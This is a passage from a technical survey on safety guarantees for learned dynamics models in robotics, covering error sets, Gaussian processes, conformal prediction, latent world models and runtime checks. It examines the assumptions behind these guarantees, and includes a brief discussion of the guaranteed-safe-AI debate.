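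According to the paper, its theorem "does not allow construction of explicit tubes in the state space", so it cannot directly guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles. The cost $C$ is at least $c_1$ times the squared distance from the recorded state, so the robot can be at most $\sqrt{d/c_1}$ away from it. But the paper doesn't calculate $d$ or $c_1$, so a planner has no numerical distance to use for keeping the robot clear of a wall. The paper suggests combining the method with controllers based on contraction, which give explicit tubes.

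The experiments therefore measure reward and have no obstacles. In the first, a simulated car with five state coordinates drives to the origin from random starting points. The target system adds one of four disturbances: hills, a biased control error, random noise on the state, or a wrong steering constant. Over 50 episodes for each disturbance, the cost was 1.5 to 5 times as high when the policy ran directly on the target system as it was with tracking. The cost with tracking was mostly close to the cost in the simulator.

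Tracking helped less when the policy had already trained with the disturbance. For a policy trained on randomly varied car parameters, tracking made performance slightly worse when the steering constant was wrong, but much better on hills or with control errors. When a simulated two-link arm had heavier links than in the simulator, the controller applied more torque to follow the recorded path, and the penalty for the extra torque cancelled the gain from better tracking.

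The experiments also leave out some of the safeguards in the theory. The policy should train on a restricted range of actions so that the tracking controller has room for corrections, but the paper omits this restriction for the car because the policy rarely came near the limits. The tracking problem has no terminal set either, so the shifted-plan argument doesn't apply to it.

### Confidence intervals in place of a fixed set

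The error set in all these methods is fixed before the system runs, so it stays just as large when new measurements show that the model is accurate. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the error during operation with a Gaussian process. This statistical model predicts the error at any state and action from the errors measured so far, and gives a standard deviation for its prediction. For the error $e_j$ in coordinate $j$, with predicted value $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, they assume that

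$$|e_j(x,u) - \mu_j(x,u)| \le \beta\,\sigma_j(x,u)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all coordinates and at all the points where the controller uses the bound. The error set is now a box centred on the predicted error, and its size depends on the state and action.

The box shrinks where there are data. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 1 before any measurement and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, one measurement lowers $\sigma$ to about 0.1 at the measured point, but only to 0.87 at a point whose error has a correlation of 0.5 with the error there. Far from the data, the box keeps its original size, so the controller is cautious there.

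The scaling factor comes from a theorem:

$$\beta = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ describes the measurement noise, and $\gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the error. $B$ is an upper bound on the complexity of the error function, measured by a norm that is small for smooth functions and large for irregular ones. With $B = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 2.5. The designer has to supply $B$, and as with the Lipschitz constant, no finite set of measurements can prove it is large enough.

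At each step, the controller plans two trajectories that start with the same action. The first is meant to accomplish the task and uses an approximate prediction of the uncertainty. The second is a safety plan, which must satisfy the constraints for every error in the boxes and return the system to a known safe region, where a backup controller can take over. If the next planning problem has no solution, the controller can finish the previous safety plan and switch to the backup. This keeps the system safe at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. As with the method of Knuth and colleagues, this probability doesn't fall with time.

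Koller and colleagues use the method to explore the dynamics of an inverted pendulum and to learn a task on a cart pole. The method is most conservative at the beginning, when the boxes are large because there is little data, so the system can't go far from the safe region. It also needs a backup controller that works before any learning.

### Learning the dynamics without leaving safety

Safe plans alone may never take the system to the states where the controller could learn most. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) make the controller seek out such states and prove that it learns enough in a finite time. The controller learns in one continuous run, without resets.

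They also use Gaussian processes. After each update, they keep all the dynamics functions that lie within the confidence intervals of every model so far, so this set of candidates can only shrink. A plan must be safe for all of them, for any bounded noise, and must end in a safe set. For at least one candidate, the plan must also visit a state where the intervals are wider than a threshold $\varepsilon_d$.

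The real system may not follow that candidate, so it may never reach the uncertain state, but it collects useful data either way. If the real trajectory comes close to the predicted one, the system takes a measurement near the uncertain state. If it ends up far away, the candidate must have been wrong by more than some smaller tolerance $\varepsilon_c$ at an earlier step, and the measurements at that step are informative.

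How far apart the trajectories can be without such an error follows from the growth formula in the first section. This leads to the threshold

$$\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c + L_w\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1})\,(\varepsilon_c + \bar\eta),$$

where $H$ is the planning horizon, $\bar\eta$ bounds the noise, and $L$ and $L_w$ are the Lipschitz constants of the closed-loop dynamics and of the interval width. For $H = 20$, $L = 1.1$, $L_w = 1$ and $\varepsilon_c = \bar\eta = 0.001$, the threshold is about 0.12. So even very small noise can limit how accurately the method is guaranteed to learn the dynamics.

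With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies all constraints at all times and the exploration ends after a bounded number of rounds. Halving $\varepsilon_c$ makes this bound at least four times as large. At the end, the controller can certify every policy that is safe on the true system with a small margin, if a continuous path of safe policies connects it to one already certified. No method that always stays safe can discover safe policies that are separated from the certified ones by unsafe policies.

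Exploring the whole state space wastes time when the task needs only part of it. A second algorithm, SageDynX, stops exploring when the best reward that any candidate function allows is close to the reward it can already guarantee. It replans as soon as it has useful measurements, and it always keeps a safe way back to the safe set but doesn't have to take it. Prajapat and colleagues apply it to car racing and to drone flight under aerodynamic effects, and report that it converges quickly while remaining safe.

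The guarantee assumes that a known policy keeps the system in the initial safe set for every candidate function, and that the controller can steer between any two states in the set within a limited time. For SageDynX, it also assumes that the dynamics inside the set are already known to within $\varepsilon_c$.

### Safety filters with neural network ensembles

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets because the exact formula requires inverting a matrix with one row for every measurement. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of neural networks instead. Each network predicts the mean and variance of the next state. The predicted variance represents noise in the system, and disagreement between the means indicates a lack of data.

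UPSi is a *predictive safety filter*. A reinforcement-learning agent proposes an action, and if that action doesn't begin a safe plan, the filter searches for the closest one that does. The plan must stay in a *certain set*, which contains the states and actions where noise makes up at least a chosen share of the total predicted variance. This set serves as the region of validity, and it grows as the agent collects data.

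Because the test compares the noise with the networks' disagreement, a noisier system can pass it with a worse model. If the disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, noise accounts for 80% of the variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead, its share is 4%. For a nearly deterministic system, the certain set could be almost empty unless the networks overestimate the noise.

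The proof assumes that the ensemble's average prediction has no error inside the certain set. The reachable sets therefore allow for noise but not for modelling error. Like SPiDR's simulators, the networks may agree but all be wrong, in which case the containment assumption fails without the filter detecting it.

The reachable sets also seem too small for the worst-case guarantee the paper claims. Each set is an ellipsoid sized by adding up variances from step to step, plus an allowance for linearisation error. Adding variances is right for independent random errors, but in the worst case bounded errors all point the same way and their sizes add up. For $x' = x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.01$, the state can be off by 0.04 after four steps, but the ellipsoid extends only $\sqrt{4} \times 0.01 = 0.02$ to either side. For the linearisation error, Frauenknecht and colleagues already use a formula that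 correctly encloses the sum of two ellipsoids. Using it for the noise as well would fix the problem, but the sets would grow faster and the filter would have to be more conservative.

In a test on a cart pole, all 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the sets, but random runs almost never contain the worst case.

In three simulated tasks, a pendulum, a cart pole and a drone with 12 state coordinates, UPSi still violated constraints, but less often than an earlier ensemble filter, and it earned similar rewards. These tests used no feedback correction, ignored the linearisation error, and allowed the optimiser to violate constraints at a penalty. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that such simplifications break the formal guarantee. UPSi also intervened more often than the earlier filter, and solving its planning problem still takes too long for use on real hardware.

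### Replacing the controller with a network

Optimisation is often slow in predictive controllers, so *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* replaces it with a network that imitates the controller. If the network's action differs from the controller's by at most $\varepsilon$, and changing the action by one unit changes the next state by at most $L_u$, the network's error acts as a disturbance of at most $L_u\varepsilon$ on the state.

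The designer chooses $\varepsilon$ first and builds an MPC that tolerates it. The planned actions stay $\varepsilon$ away from their limits. The constraints on the state $n$ steps ahead shrink by

$$\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}\,(L_u\varepsilon + \bar\eta),$$

where $\bar\eta$ bounds any other disturbance. This is the open-loop growth formula again, because the plans contain no feedback correction.

The network then has to meet the bound. Suppose its error at every training point is at most $\varepsilon_D$, and $L_{\text{MPC}}$ and $L_{\text{NN}}$ are the Lipschitz constants of the controller and the network. The error is at most $\varepsilon$ wherever there is a training point within a distance of

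$$\frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}}}$$

and the controller is smooth between the two points. Under these conditions, the network inherits the recursive feasibility and stability of the MPC.

The main example is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon_D = 0.01$, the distance is 0.006, and covering the state space took 6.4 million training points. The network takes 0.59 milliseconds per action on average, about 35 times faster than the MPC. It violated no constraints in 100 runs of 160 steps.

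The largest error in these runs was 0.0009, so the bound of 0.05 was nearly 60 times larger than these runs required. A tighter bound would need far more data. Reducing both $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_D$ by a factor of five also divides the distance by five, which in four dimensions takes about $5^4 = 625$ times as many points, or four billion.

The word "certified" in the title also needs qualification. The paper estimates $L_{\text{MPC}}$ from slopes at 10,000 points, which can give too low a value. An MPC's actions can also change abruptly where a different constraint becomes active. Even when training points are dense, the nearest one may lie on the other side of such a change, as the paper acknowledges.

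The constraint tightening grows with the planning horizon. In a second example, a drone moves vertically and plans 30 steps ahead with $L = 1.05$. By the end of the plan, the tightening takes up 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range. According to the paper, a tube controller with feedback could limit this growth if the feedback makes deviations shrink.

Both simulated systems follow the equations that the MPC uses, apart from noise of at most 0.001 per step. On a real plant, $\bar\eta$ would also have to cover the modelling error. The stability theorem assumes that this disturbance is random and independent from step to step, which a modelling error is not. The constraint tightening doesn't need this assumption, but a larger $\bar\eta$ would leave the plan little room. For the reactor, where $L = 1.11$ and the plan looks 10 steps ahead, the tightening already takes up about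 a quarter of the 0.4-wide range of each concentration. If $\bar\eta$ were 0.01 instead of 0.001, less than 0.05 of that range would be left for the last tightened step of the plan.

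## World models learned from images and bounds that hold with a probability

In the previous sections, the state consists of physical quantities such as positions and speeds. A robot that handles a rope has no obvious list of such quantities, and it may see the rope only through a camera. A *latent world model* learns a list of numbers from the images to use as the state.

### From an image to a short vector

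A neural network called the *encoder* turns each image into a short *latent vector*, and a second network predicts the next vector from the current one and the action. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train such a model for two simulated robot arms that hold a rope between them. The encoder reduces each 224 by 224 colour image, about 150,000 numbers, to 12 numbers. A single image doesn't show how fast the rope is moving, so they append the change in these 12 numbers since the previous image, which gives a latent state $s$ of 24 numbers.

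The modelling error has the same form as before,

$$e = s' - g(s,u),$$

where $s'$ comes from encoding the next real image. If $e$ always lies in an error set $W$, the containment argument works as usual.

An error in a latent vector is hard to interpret. An error of 0.1 could correspond to a millimetre of rope or to ten centimetres, and this can vary across the latent space. Multiplying the encoder's outputs by ten and rescaling the predictor to match would make every error ten times larger without changing the robot's behaviour.

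The encoder can also drop information that matters for safety. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector has no prediction error, so $W = \{0\}$ is a correct error set, but a proof that uses it establishes nothing about the robot. Nath and colleagues add a term to the training loss to prevent this collapse, but a partial loss of information is harder to rule out. Suppose an encoder records the pose of a robot arm but not the glass at the edge of the table, because the glass never moves in the training videos. The model can then predict the vectors perfectly while the arm knocks the glass over. A classifier that labels vectors as safe or unsafe can't detect the danger, because the vector is the same with and without the glass.

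A third problem appears where the model has no data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car must stay out of a rectangular region that never appears in the training data. The model predicts that a car driving into the region will jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted vector looks normal, so a check on the vector alone would miss the error.

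### Split conformal prediction

No solver can prove a bound on these errors, because nobody has equations for the camera images. Most recent papers estimate the bound with *split conformal prediction*, which needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor an assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

The designer keeps $n$ recorded examples out of training and computes a score for each, such as the size of the model's error. To get a bound that a new score exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$, one sorts the scores and takes the one with rank

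$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Suppose the 19 scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19 millimetres. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the rank is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the bound is 18 millimetres. A new score can fall into any of 20 places in the sorted list. If it is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 20 scores is equally likely, then each place has probability 1/20. Since 18 of the places are at or below the bound, the bound holds with probability 18/20. For $\alpha = 0.01$ the rank would be 20, more than the number of scores, so the method gives an infinite bound. A finite 99% bound requires at least 99 scores.

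The bound doesn't limit how large the remaining 10% of errors can be. A new error could be 19 millimetres or two metres.

### Steps, trajectories and deployments

The meaning of the 90% depends on the score. If each score is the error of one step, the bound covers one new step with probability 90%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them stay within the bound over 20 steps is about 12%. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps. With 0.5% per step, the failure probabilities of 20 steps add up to at most 10%, whether or not the errors are independent. This requires at least 199 scores, and the bound is larger because it comes from further out in the tail of the score distribution.

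Alternatively, each score can be the largest error in a recorded trajectory. Nineteen trajectories are then enough for a bound that holds at every step of a new trajectory with probability 90%. The errors within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way, but the trajectories must be exchangeable.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs, which matters when many deployments share one calibration. A company that calibrates once and sells 1,000 robots uses the same bound in all of them. If the 19 scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, there is about an 8% chance that the bound's true coverage is below 80%. In that case, we would expect more than 200 of the 1,000 robots to exceed the bound on their first run. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses a stricter guarantee with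 two probabilities, one for a new score exceeding the bound and one for the calibration set producing a bound that new scores exceed too often. This guarantee requires independent scores, not just exchangeable ones. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the designer needs at least 29 scores, and with exactly 29 the bound is the largest of them.

### Verifying a controller that sees through a camera

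Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, study controllers that choose an action from a camera image. They know the equations of motion but have no formula for the camera, so they train a network to replace the camera. The network takes a physical state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and draws a 96 by 96 greyscale image of it. This is the reverse of what an encoder does, and the network's inputs are all physical quantities rather than latent vectors.

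The training loss has two terms. The first compares the drawn image with the real one and gives more weight to dark pixels, which usually belong to the moving object. The second compares the controller's actions for the two images, because a visual flaw matters for safety only if it changes what the controller does.

The verifier takes a small cell of starting states and computes a set that contains every image the network can generate from them. From this set it computes all possible actions, then all possible next states, and repeats this for 20 steps. It represents the sets as star sets, which resemble zonotopes except that the coefficients $\lambda_i$ must also satisfy linear constraints. A cell passes if all its final states lie in the goal set.

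To transfer this result to the system with the real camera, Geng and colleagues sample starting states at random. From each one they run the system twice, once with the real camera and once with the network in its place. The score is the largest distance between the two runs,

$$\delta = \max_{t \le T} \|s_t - \hat s_t\|_1,$$

where the norm adds up the differences in all the state coordinates. The conformal bound $\Delta$ on this score then enlarges the computed sets.

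The bound covers the accumulated deviation over the whole run, so the method doesn't need a one-step error set or a formula for how errors grow. But the bound holds for only one controller, one horizon and one distribution of starting states, so retraining the controller requires collecting new runs. A one-step error set could in principle be used with any controller that stays in the region where the set is valid.

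The table shows the share of successful cells that the verifier could confirm, before and after it enlarged the final set by a 95% bound. Geng and colleagues established the ground truth by running 100 starts from each cell with the real camera.

| Task | Bound $\Delta$ | Confirmed without the bound | Confirmed with the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCar | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
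| CartPole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

Even without the bound, the verifier never confirmed a cell that failed in these runs. The bound therefore corrected no mistakes in these tests, but without it the result would apply only to the artificial camera.

Geng and colleagues attribute the collapse on CartPole to unstable dynamics that amplify small errors. Their choice of score probably also contributes. The goal only requires the pole to be within 12 degrees, or 0.209 radians, of upright at the last step. Their bound covers the sum of the deviations in the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, at the step where that sum is largest, and the program adds the full bound to the angle. The computed angles must therefore stay within 0.116 radians of upright to meet the goal. A conformal bound on the final angle alone would be no larger and would still support the same claim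 about the goal.

For comparison, Geng and colleagues verified the same controllers with an image generator from earlier work that also takes random latent variables as input. Since these have no physical meaning, the range to verify is arbitrary, and the earlier work had used $-0.8$ to $0.8$. The generator's deviation bound on CartPole was 1.47, about sixteen times larger. (On MountainCar, the text reports that the verifier rejected every cell with this generator. If the percentages have the same meaning as in the table above, the published figures imply that it accepted every cell, including the third that fail.)

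The 95% guarantee applies to a start drawn at random from the whole starting region, not to each cell. The paper gives one bound per task, and CartPole has 3,600 cells. If the starts are spread evenly, the 5% of runs that may exceed the bound could include every run from 180 of those cells. So a robot that always starts in the same confirmed cell has no 95% guarantee unless someone calibrates the bound for that cell.

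The theorem covers all 20 steps, but the program enlarges only the final set. This is enough to check a goal at the last step, but the program would also have to enlarge the earlier sets to show that a robot avoids an obstacle on the way. The tests ran entirely in simulation, where the "real" camera is the benchmark's own rendering program and the equations of motion are exact. On a physical system, the same score would include errors in the equations of motion, because it compares complete runs.

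### Conformal error sets in the latent space

Nath and colleagues use conformal prediction one step at a time, to get an error set for a latent model. They then plan with a form of robust predictive control. Their error set is an ellipsoid,

$$W(s,u) = \{\, e : e^\top \Sigma(s,u)^{-1} e \le q \,\}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes which latent coordinates tend to have large errors and how the errors vary together. The method estimates $\Sigma$ from half of the calibration data and uses the other half to find the size $q$. For a plan of $T$ steps with a permitted failure probability $\delta$, it calibrates each step at $\delta/T$. The planner optimises the path together with the feedback that corrects deviations, and computes a tube of latent states around the path.

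The tube has to avoid unsafe latent states, so Nath and colleagues train a classifier that gives each latent vector a safety score. They then raise the threshold for "safe" until at most a fraction $\delta$ of held-out unsafe images pass as safe. The classifier probably misses unsafe images near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which a robot approaching an obstacle reaches first, so the miss rate during operation could be higher than $\delta$. The theorem about the tube also doesn't include the classifier's failure probability, which would have to be added.

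They tested the planner on three simulated tasks with 35 start-goal pairs each. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the safety constraint.

| Task | Constraints and tube | Constraints without a tube | No constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-joint arm, forbidden angles | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Moving a cube, height limit | 94 | 31 | 0 |
| Rope over an obstacle | 100 | 69 | 54 |

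The tube made a large difference for the cube and the rope but none for the two-joint arm. Fewer rope runs reached the goal with the tube (89%) than without it (92%) or without constraints (100%). A perfect record in 35 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with real robot arms, but they used the planner that has no constraints or tubes, so the hardware test provides no evidence about safety.

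The guarantee is much weaker than these results. The reported failure level for the rope is 0.4. If this refers to a whole plan, the tube contains the real latent states for all ten steps with a probability of at least 60%. If it refers to each step, the ten failure probabilities add up to more than 1 and there is no guarantee. The theorem covers only a single ten-step plan, while recorded rope episodes average about 80 steps. It also uses linear equations to describe deviations from the plan and doesn't account for the linearisation error, so the tube could be too small when the deviations are large.

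### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

An error set calibrated on familiar data doesn't help in the example of the car that jumps to safety, because the training data doesn't cover the region the car enters. Seo and colleagues propose a safety filter called UNISafe for such cases. They train several networks to predict the next latent vector and measure how much the predictions disagree, using a formula that separates disagreement from ordinary noise. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the predicted state counts as a failure, just as a collapsed tower or a dropped block would.

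Reinforcement learning inside the world model then produces an estimate of whether the robot can still avoid all failures from a given latent state, and a fallback policy that tries to avoid them. The filter lets the robot act freely while the estimate stays above a small margin, and switches to the fallback otherwise. Staying within the model's region of validity is in effect one of the safety constraints.

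The threshold comes from conformal prediction on whole trajectories. Each trajectory's score is a high quantile of its disagreement values, so a few noisy steps don't determine it. The guarantee limits false alarms, because most familiar trajectories will have few steps above the threshold. It doesn't limit missed hazards, since the calibration data contain only familiar transitions and can't show how often the networks agree on unfamiliar ones.

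In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 starts with each filter:

| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it replaced more than a third of the actions and still failed in one run out of five. In a test with the simulated car, the filter identified 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold but only 43% when the threshold was 0.3 higher.

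Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. They describe their guarantee as covering only the detector of unfamiliar transitions, not the whole system.

### A new policy and old calibration data

Exchangeability fails easily in control, because the policy determines which states and actions occur. Suppose 90% of the movements in the calibration data are slow and have small errors, and the 90% bound just covers them. If a new policy moves fast half the time, about half of its errors exceed the bound, even though the robot and the model are the same.

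Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect with a published world model and 192 recorded transitions of a real Franka robot arm. The model's error correlated strongly with the size of the movement. They drew calibration samples that favoured small movements and test samples that favoured large ones. Without any shift between the two, the nominal 90% sets covered 90.2% of the test outcomes. As the shift grew, coverage fell to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0%.

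Weighting the calibration scores can correct this. Each score's weight is how often its state and action occur under the new policy, divided by how often they occurred under the old one. This is the ratio for visiting the state multiplied by the ratio for choosing the action there. With these weights, coverage returned to about 91%. But the weighting relies heavily on a few scores with large weights, so at the strongest shift, 500 scores were only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 made better use of the data but lowered coverage to 84%.

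The experimental setup favoured weighting because every test transition came from the same pool as the calibration data. If a new policy enters states the old one never visited, no finite weight can make up for the missing scores. The weights also depended on a single known feature. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the difficulty of evaluating such quantities in high-dimensional spaces has limited the practical use of these methods.

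Widening the safety margin after measuring errors makes the controller more cautious, which changes the policy and can therefore shift the distribution of errors, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out. According to Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, conformal guarantees for predictive controllers also hold only if the deployment environment matches the one that supplied the data.

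Nath and colleagues explicitly assume exchangeability in their theorem, and the cube task shows why this assumption is doubtful. Their calibration data come from the expert runs they also used to train the model. A planner based on this model tends to lift the cube, but the safe planner has to keep it below 9 centimetres, so the safe planner probably visits different states from the expert. They also require the tube to stay inside an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states. This prevents large excursions, but a policy can still spend most of its time in the parts of the ellipsoid where the model is worst.

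Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, state the condition even more precisely. They train a policy to follow reference paths, with a reward based on a learned metric in which a good policy makes deviations shrink. The score of a calibration run is the largest error of the dynamics model along it, and $Q$ is the conformal bound on this score. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the average tracking error is at most

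$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar m}\,Q}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which deviations shrink and $\bar m$ is the largest eigenvalue allowed in the metric.

The theorem requires the calibration scores to be exchangeable with the score of a *contracting policy*, which makes deviations shrink at rate $\lambda$. It also requires the trained policy to have a lower cumulative tracking error than the contracting policy. The exchangeability condition therefore concerns a policy that the robot doesn't run. The theory assumes that a contracting policy exists, but to meet the condition, a designer would have to find one and collect the calibration runs with it, or show that other runs give the same distribution of scores.

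The printed formula also divides the root of the summed squared errors by the number of steps $\kappa$. For any bounded error, this goes to zero as $\kappa$ grows, so the inequality holds trivially. Cho and colleagues presumably meant to divide by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, which gives the root-mean-square error. Even then, a bound on the average would allow a single large deviation that causes a collision with a wall.

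### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same questions have come up in a debate about AI systems in general. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, an approach with three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model.

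Critics ask what such a proof is worth if the real world departs from the model. One suggestion is to look instead for guarantees like those in learning theory, which hold for any distribution of data as long as it is the same in training and in use. Defenders reply that this condition is a very simple world model, and that useful specifications need a more detailed one that describes physics and perhaps human behaviour. They also argue that a guarantee doesn't require a perfectly accurate model, citing the verification of aircraft controllers. They propose monitoring the system while it runs. If there were signs that the model was wrong, the system would switch to a safe mode in which people could turn it off.

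Conformal prediction, which gives the kind of guarantee the critics ask for, doesn't avoid the problem. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, a change in the actions alone reduced its coverage from 90% to 55%. The defenders are right that an inaccurate model can still support a proof, since the error set is meant to cover the inaccuracy, but someone still has to show that the set is large enough.

If the state is measurable, it's a good idea to compute the modelling error after each step, because an error outside $W$ proves that the containment assumption is false. By then the system may already have left the tube, so the fallback has to work from states that the proof didn't cover. Stopping is often enough for a robot arm on a table, but not for a drone in the air. The fallback also shouldn't depend on the model that has just failed, yet UNISafe trains its fallback policy inside the world model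 whose errors the policy is meant to guard against. A monitor that measures errors only in the latent vector can't detect the glass that the encoder left out, so it needs a separate sensor or a separate way of processing the images.

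## What a false assumption does to the guarantee

When a modelling error falls outside the error set, the proof no longer applies to that run. The state may still stay within every guaranteed limit, it may exceed one of them without causing damage, or the system may fail completely.

The scalar example from the first section can show all of these outcomes. The real system is $x' = 1.2x + u$, the model is $x' = x + u$, and the policy is $u = -0.5x$. With $W = [-0.2,\,0.2]$, the proof guarantees that a state starting in $|x| \le 1$ stays there. It also gives a tighter bound on $|x|$ after $k$ steps, $0.4 + 0.6\times 0.5^k$, which falls from 1 toward 0.4.

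### A motor that weakens

Suppose the real system changes to $x' = 1.2x + bu$, where $b$ starts at 1 and falls as the motor wears. A heavier load has a similar effect, because the same force moves the system less. The modelling error under the policy is now $(0.7 - 0.5b)\,x$, and the real loop follows $x' = (1.2 - 0.5b)\,x$. The table shows a run that starts at $x = 1$.

| $b$ | Largest error on $\lvert x\rvert \le 1$ | State after 10 steps | Steps at which the state exceeds its limit |
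| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.03 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 to 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | all |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.63 | all |

The error bound of 0.2 is false as soon as $b$ drops below 1, but the interval $|x| \le 1$ stays invariant until $b$ reaches 0.4. Below that, the state diverges. So after the proof stops applying, the motor can lose more than half its remaining strength before the system fails.

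A designer who expects wear can use a larger error set from the start. With $W = [-0.5,\,0.5]$, the proof covers every $b$ from 0.4 to 2.4 and still shows that $|x| \le 1$ is invariant, but it no longer guarantees that the state settles within 0.4. The designer can instead keep the old $W$ and shrink the region of validity. At $b = 0.8$, the error stays within 0.2 when $|x| \le 0.67$, and this smaller interval is also invariant, so the proof still holds for runs that start inside it.

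*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* proves that in continuous time, the bound only needs to hold on the boundary of a suitable set inside the computed safe set, not throughout the region, because the state can't leave the set without crossing that boundary. A discrete-time system can jump over the boundary in one step, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

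Wear is hard to include in a model in advance. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review of methods for walking robots, notes that fitting a model to measurements does not handle slow drift from wear or recalibration well. Corrections learned from real data also often fail outside the conditions in which the data was collected.

### Checking the error set during operation

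A runtime check that compares each modelling error with $W$ can disprove the containment assumption but can't confirm it, because the errors may be small only in the states the system has visited.

For example, suppose $b$ has fallen to 0.3 and the state is 0.01. The loop is already unstable, but the error is only 0.0055. The state grows by 5% a step, and the error first exceeds 0.2 after 74 steps, when the state is 0.37. The controller then has about 20 steps before the state passes 1. If the designer had used the state-dependent bound $|w| \le 0.2|x|$, the first error would have exceeded its limit of 0.002. A state-dependent error set can therefore give a much earlier warning, but only if the sensors are accurate enough to measure such small errors.

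Recalibrating on recent data can make things worse for the same reason. At $b = 0.5$, a system that has stayed within $|x| \le 0.1$ has had errors of at most 0.045. If the designer uses this as the new bound for all of $|x| \le 1$, the proof implies that a state of 1 drops to at most 0.545 in one step, but the real state drops only to 0.95.

*A General Safety Framework* reports a similar case with a real quadrotor. The drone learned to follow a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres, and a safety controller took over whenever the drone reached the edge of the computed safe set. The initial error set allowed unmodelled accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. After ten seconds of flight, the program fitted a Gaussian process to the measured errors and computed a new error set and safe set. With so little data, the new error set was too small and the new safe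 set was too large.

A runtime check detected the problem. The program sets the error bound so that, according to the Gaussian process, it contains the error at each state with 95% probability. As new measurements arrive, the program recomputes this probability for the current state and switches to the safety controller if it falls below a threshold. For instance, if the estimated error moves by one standard deviation, the probability drops from 95% to 83%. In the experiment, the measured errors kept approaching the edge of the new set, so the safety controller repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a safe set between the first two in size, and the drone could follow the path again.

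In another experiment, the researchers switched on a fan near a lighter quadrotor after about 45 seconds. The error set allowed for errors of up to 2 m/s² but didn't account for wind. Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the safety controller took over near the floor, and the drone avoided the windy region for the rest of the flight.

The fan experiment is good evidence that a runtime check can prevent crashes, although the paper shows only one flight with the check and one without. The fan's effect also grew gradually as the drone descended, so the drone met a weaker disturbance first. A sudden gust would give less warning. The check also tests the bound only at the current state and can't ensure that the safety controller's later actions will work.

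*A General Safety Framework* suggests handling slow drift by adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less. The estimated uncertainty then grows again in places the drone hasn't visited recently. This is reasonable, but the designer has to choose how fast old measurements lose weight, which amounts to assuming how fast the system drifts.

### Lifetime validity in sim-to-real transfer

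A guarantee for a single policy isn't enough if engineers keep retraining the controller in a simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a method, Dejavu, for an unlimited sequence of such updates. Dejavu counts a policy as safe if the policy's expected total cost on the real system, with later costs discounted, is below a fixed limit. It doesn't use an error set.

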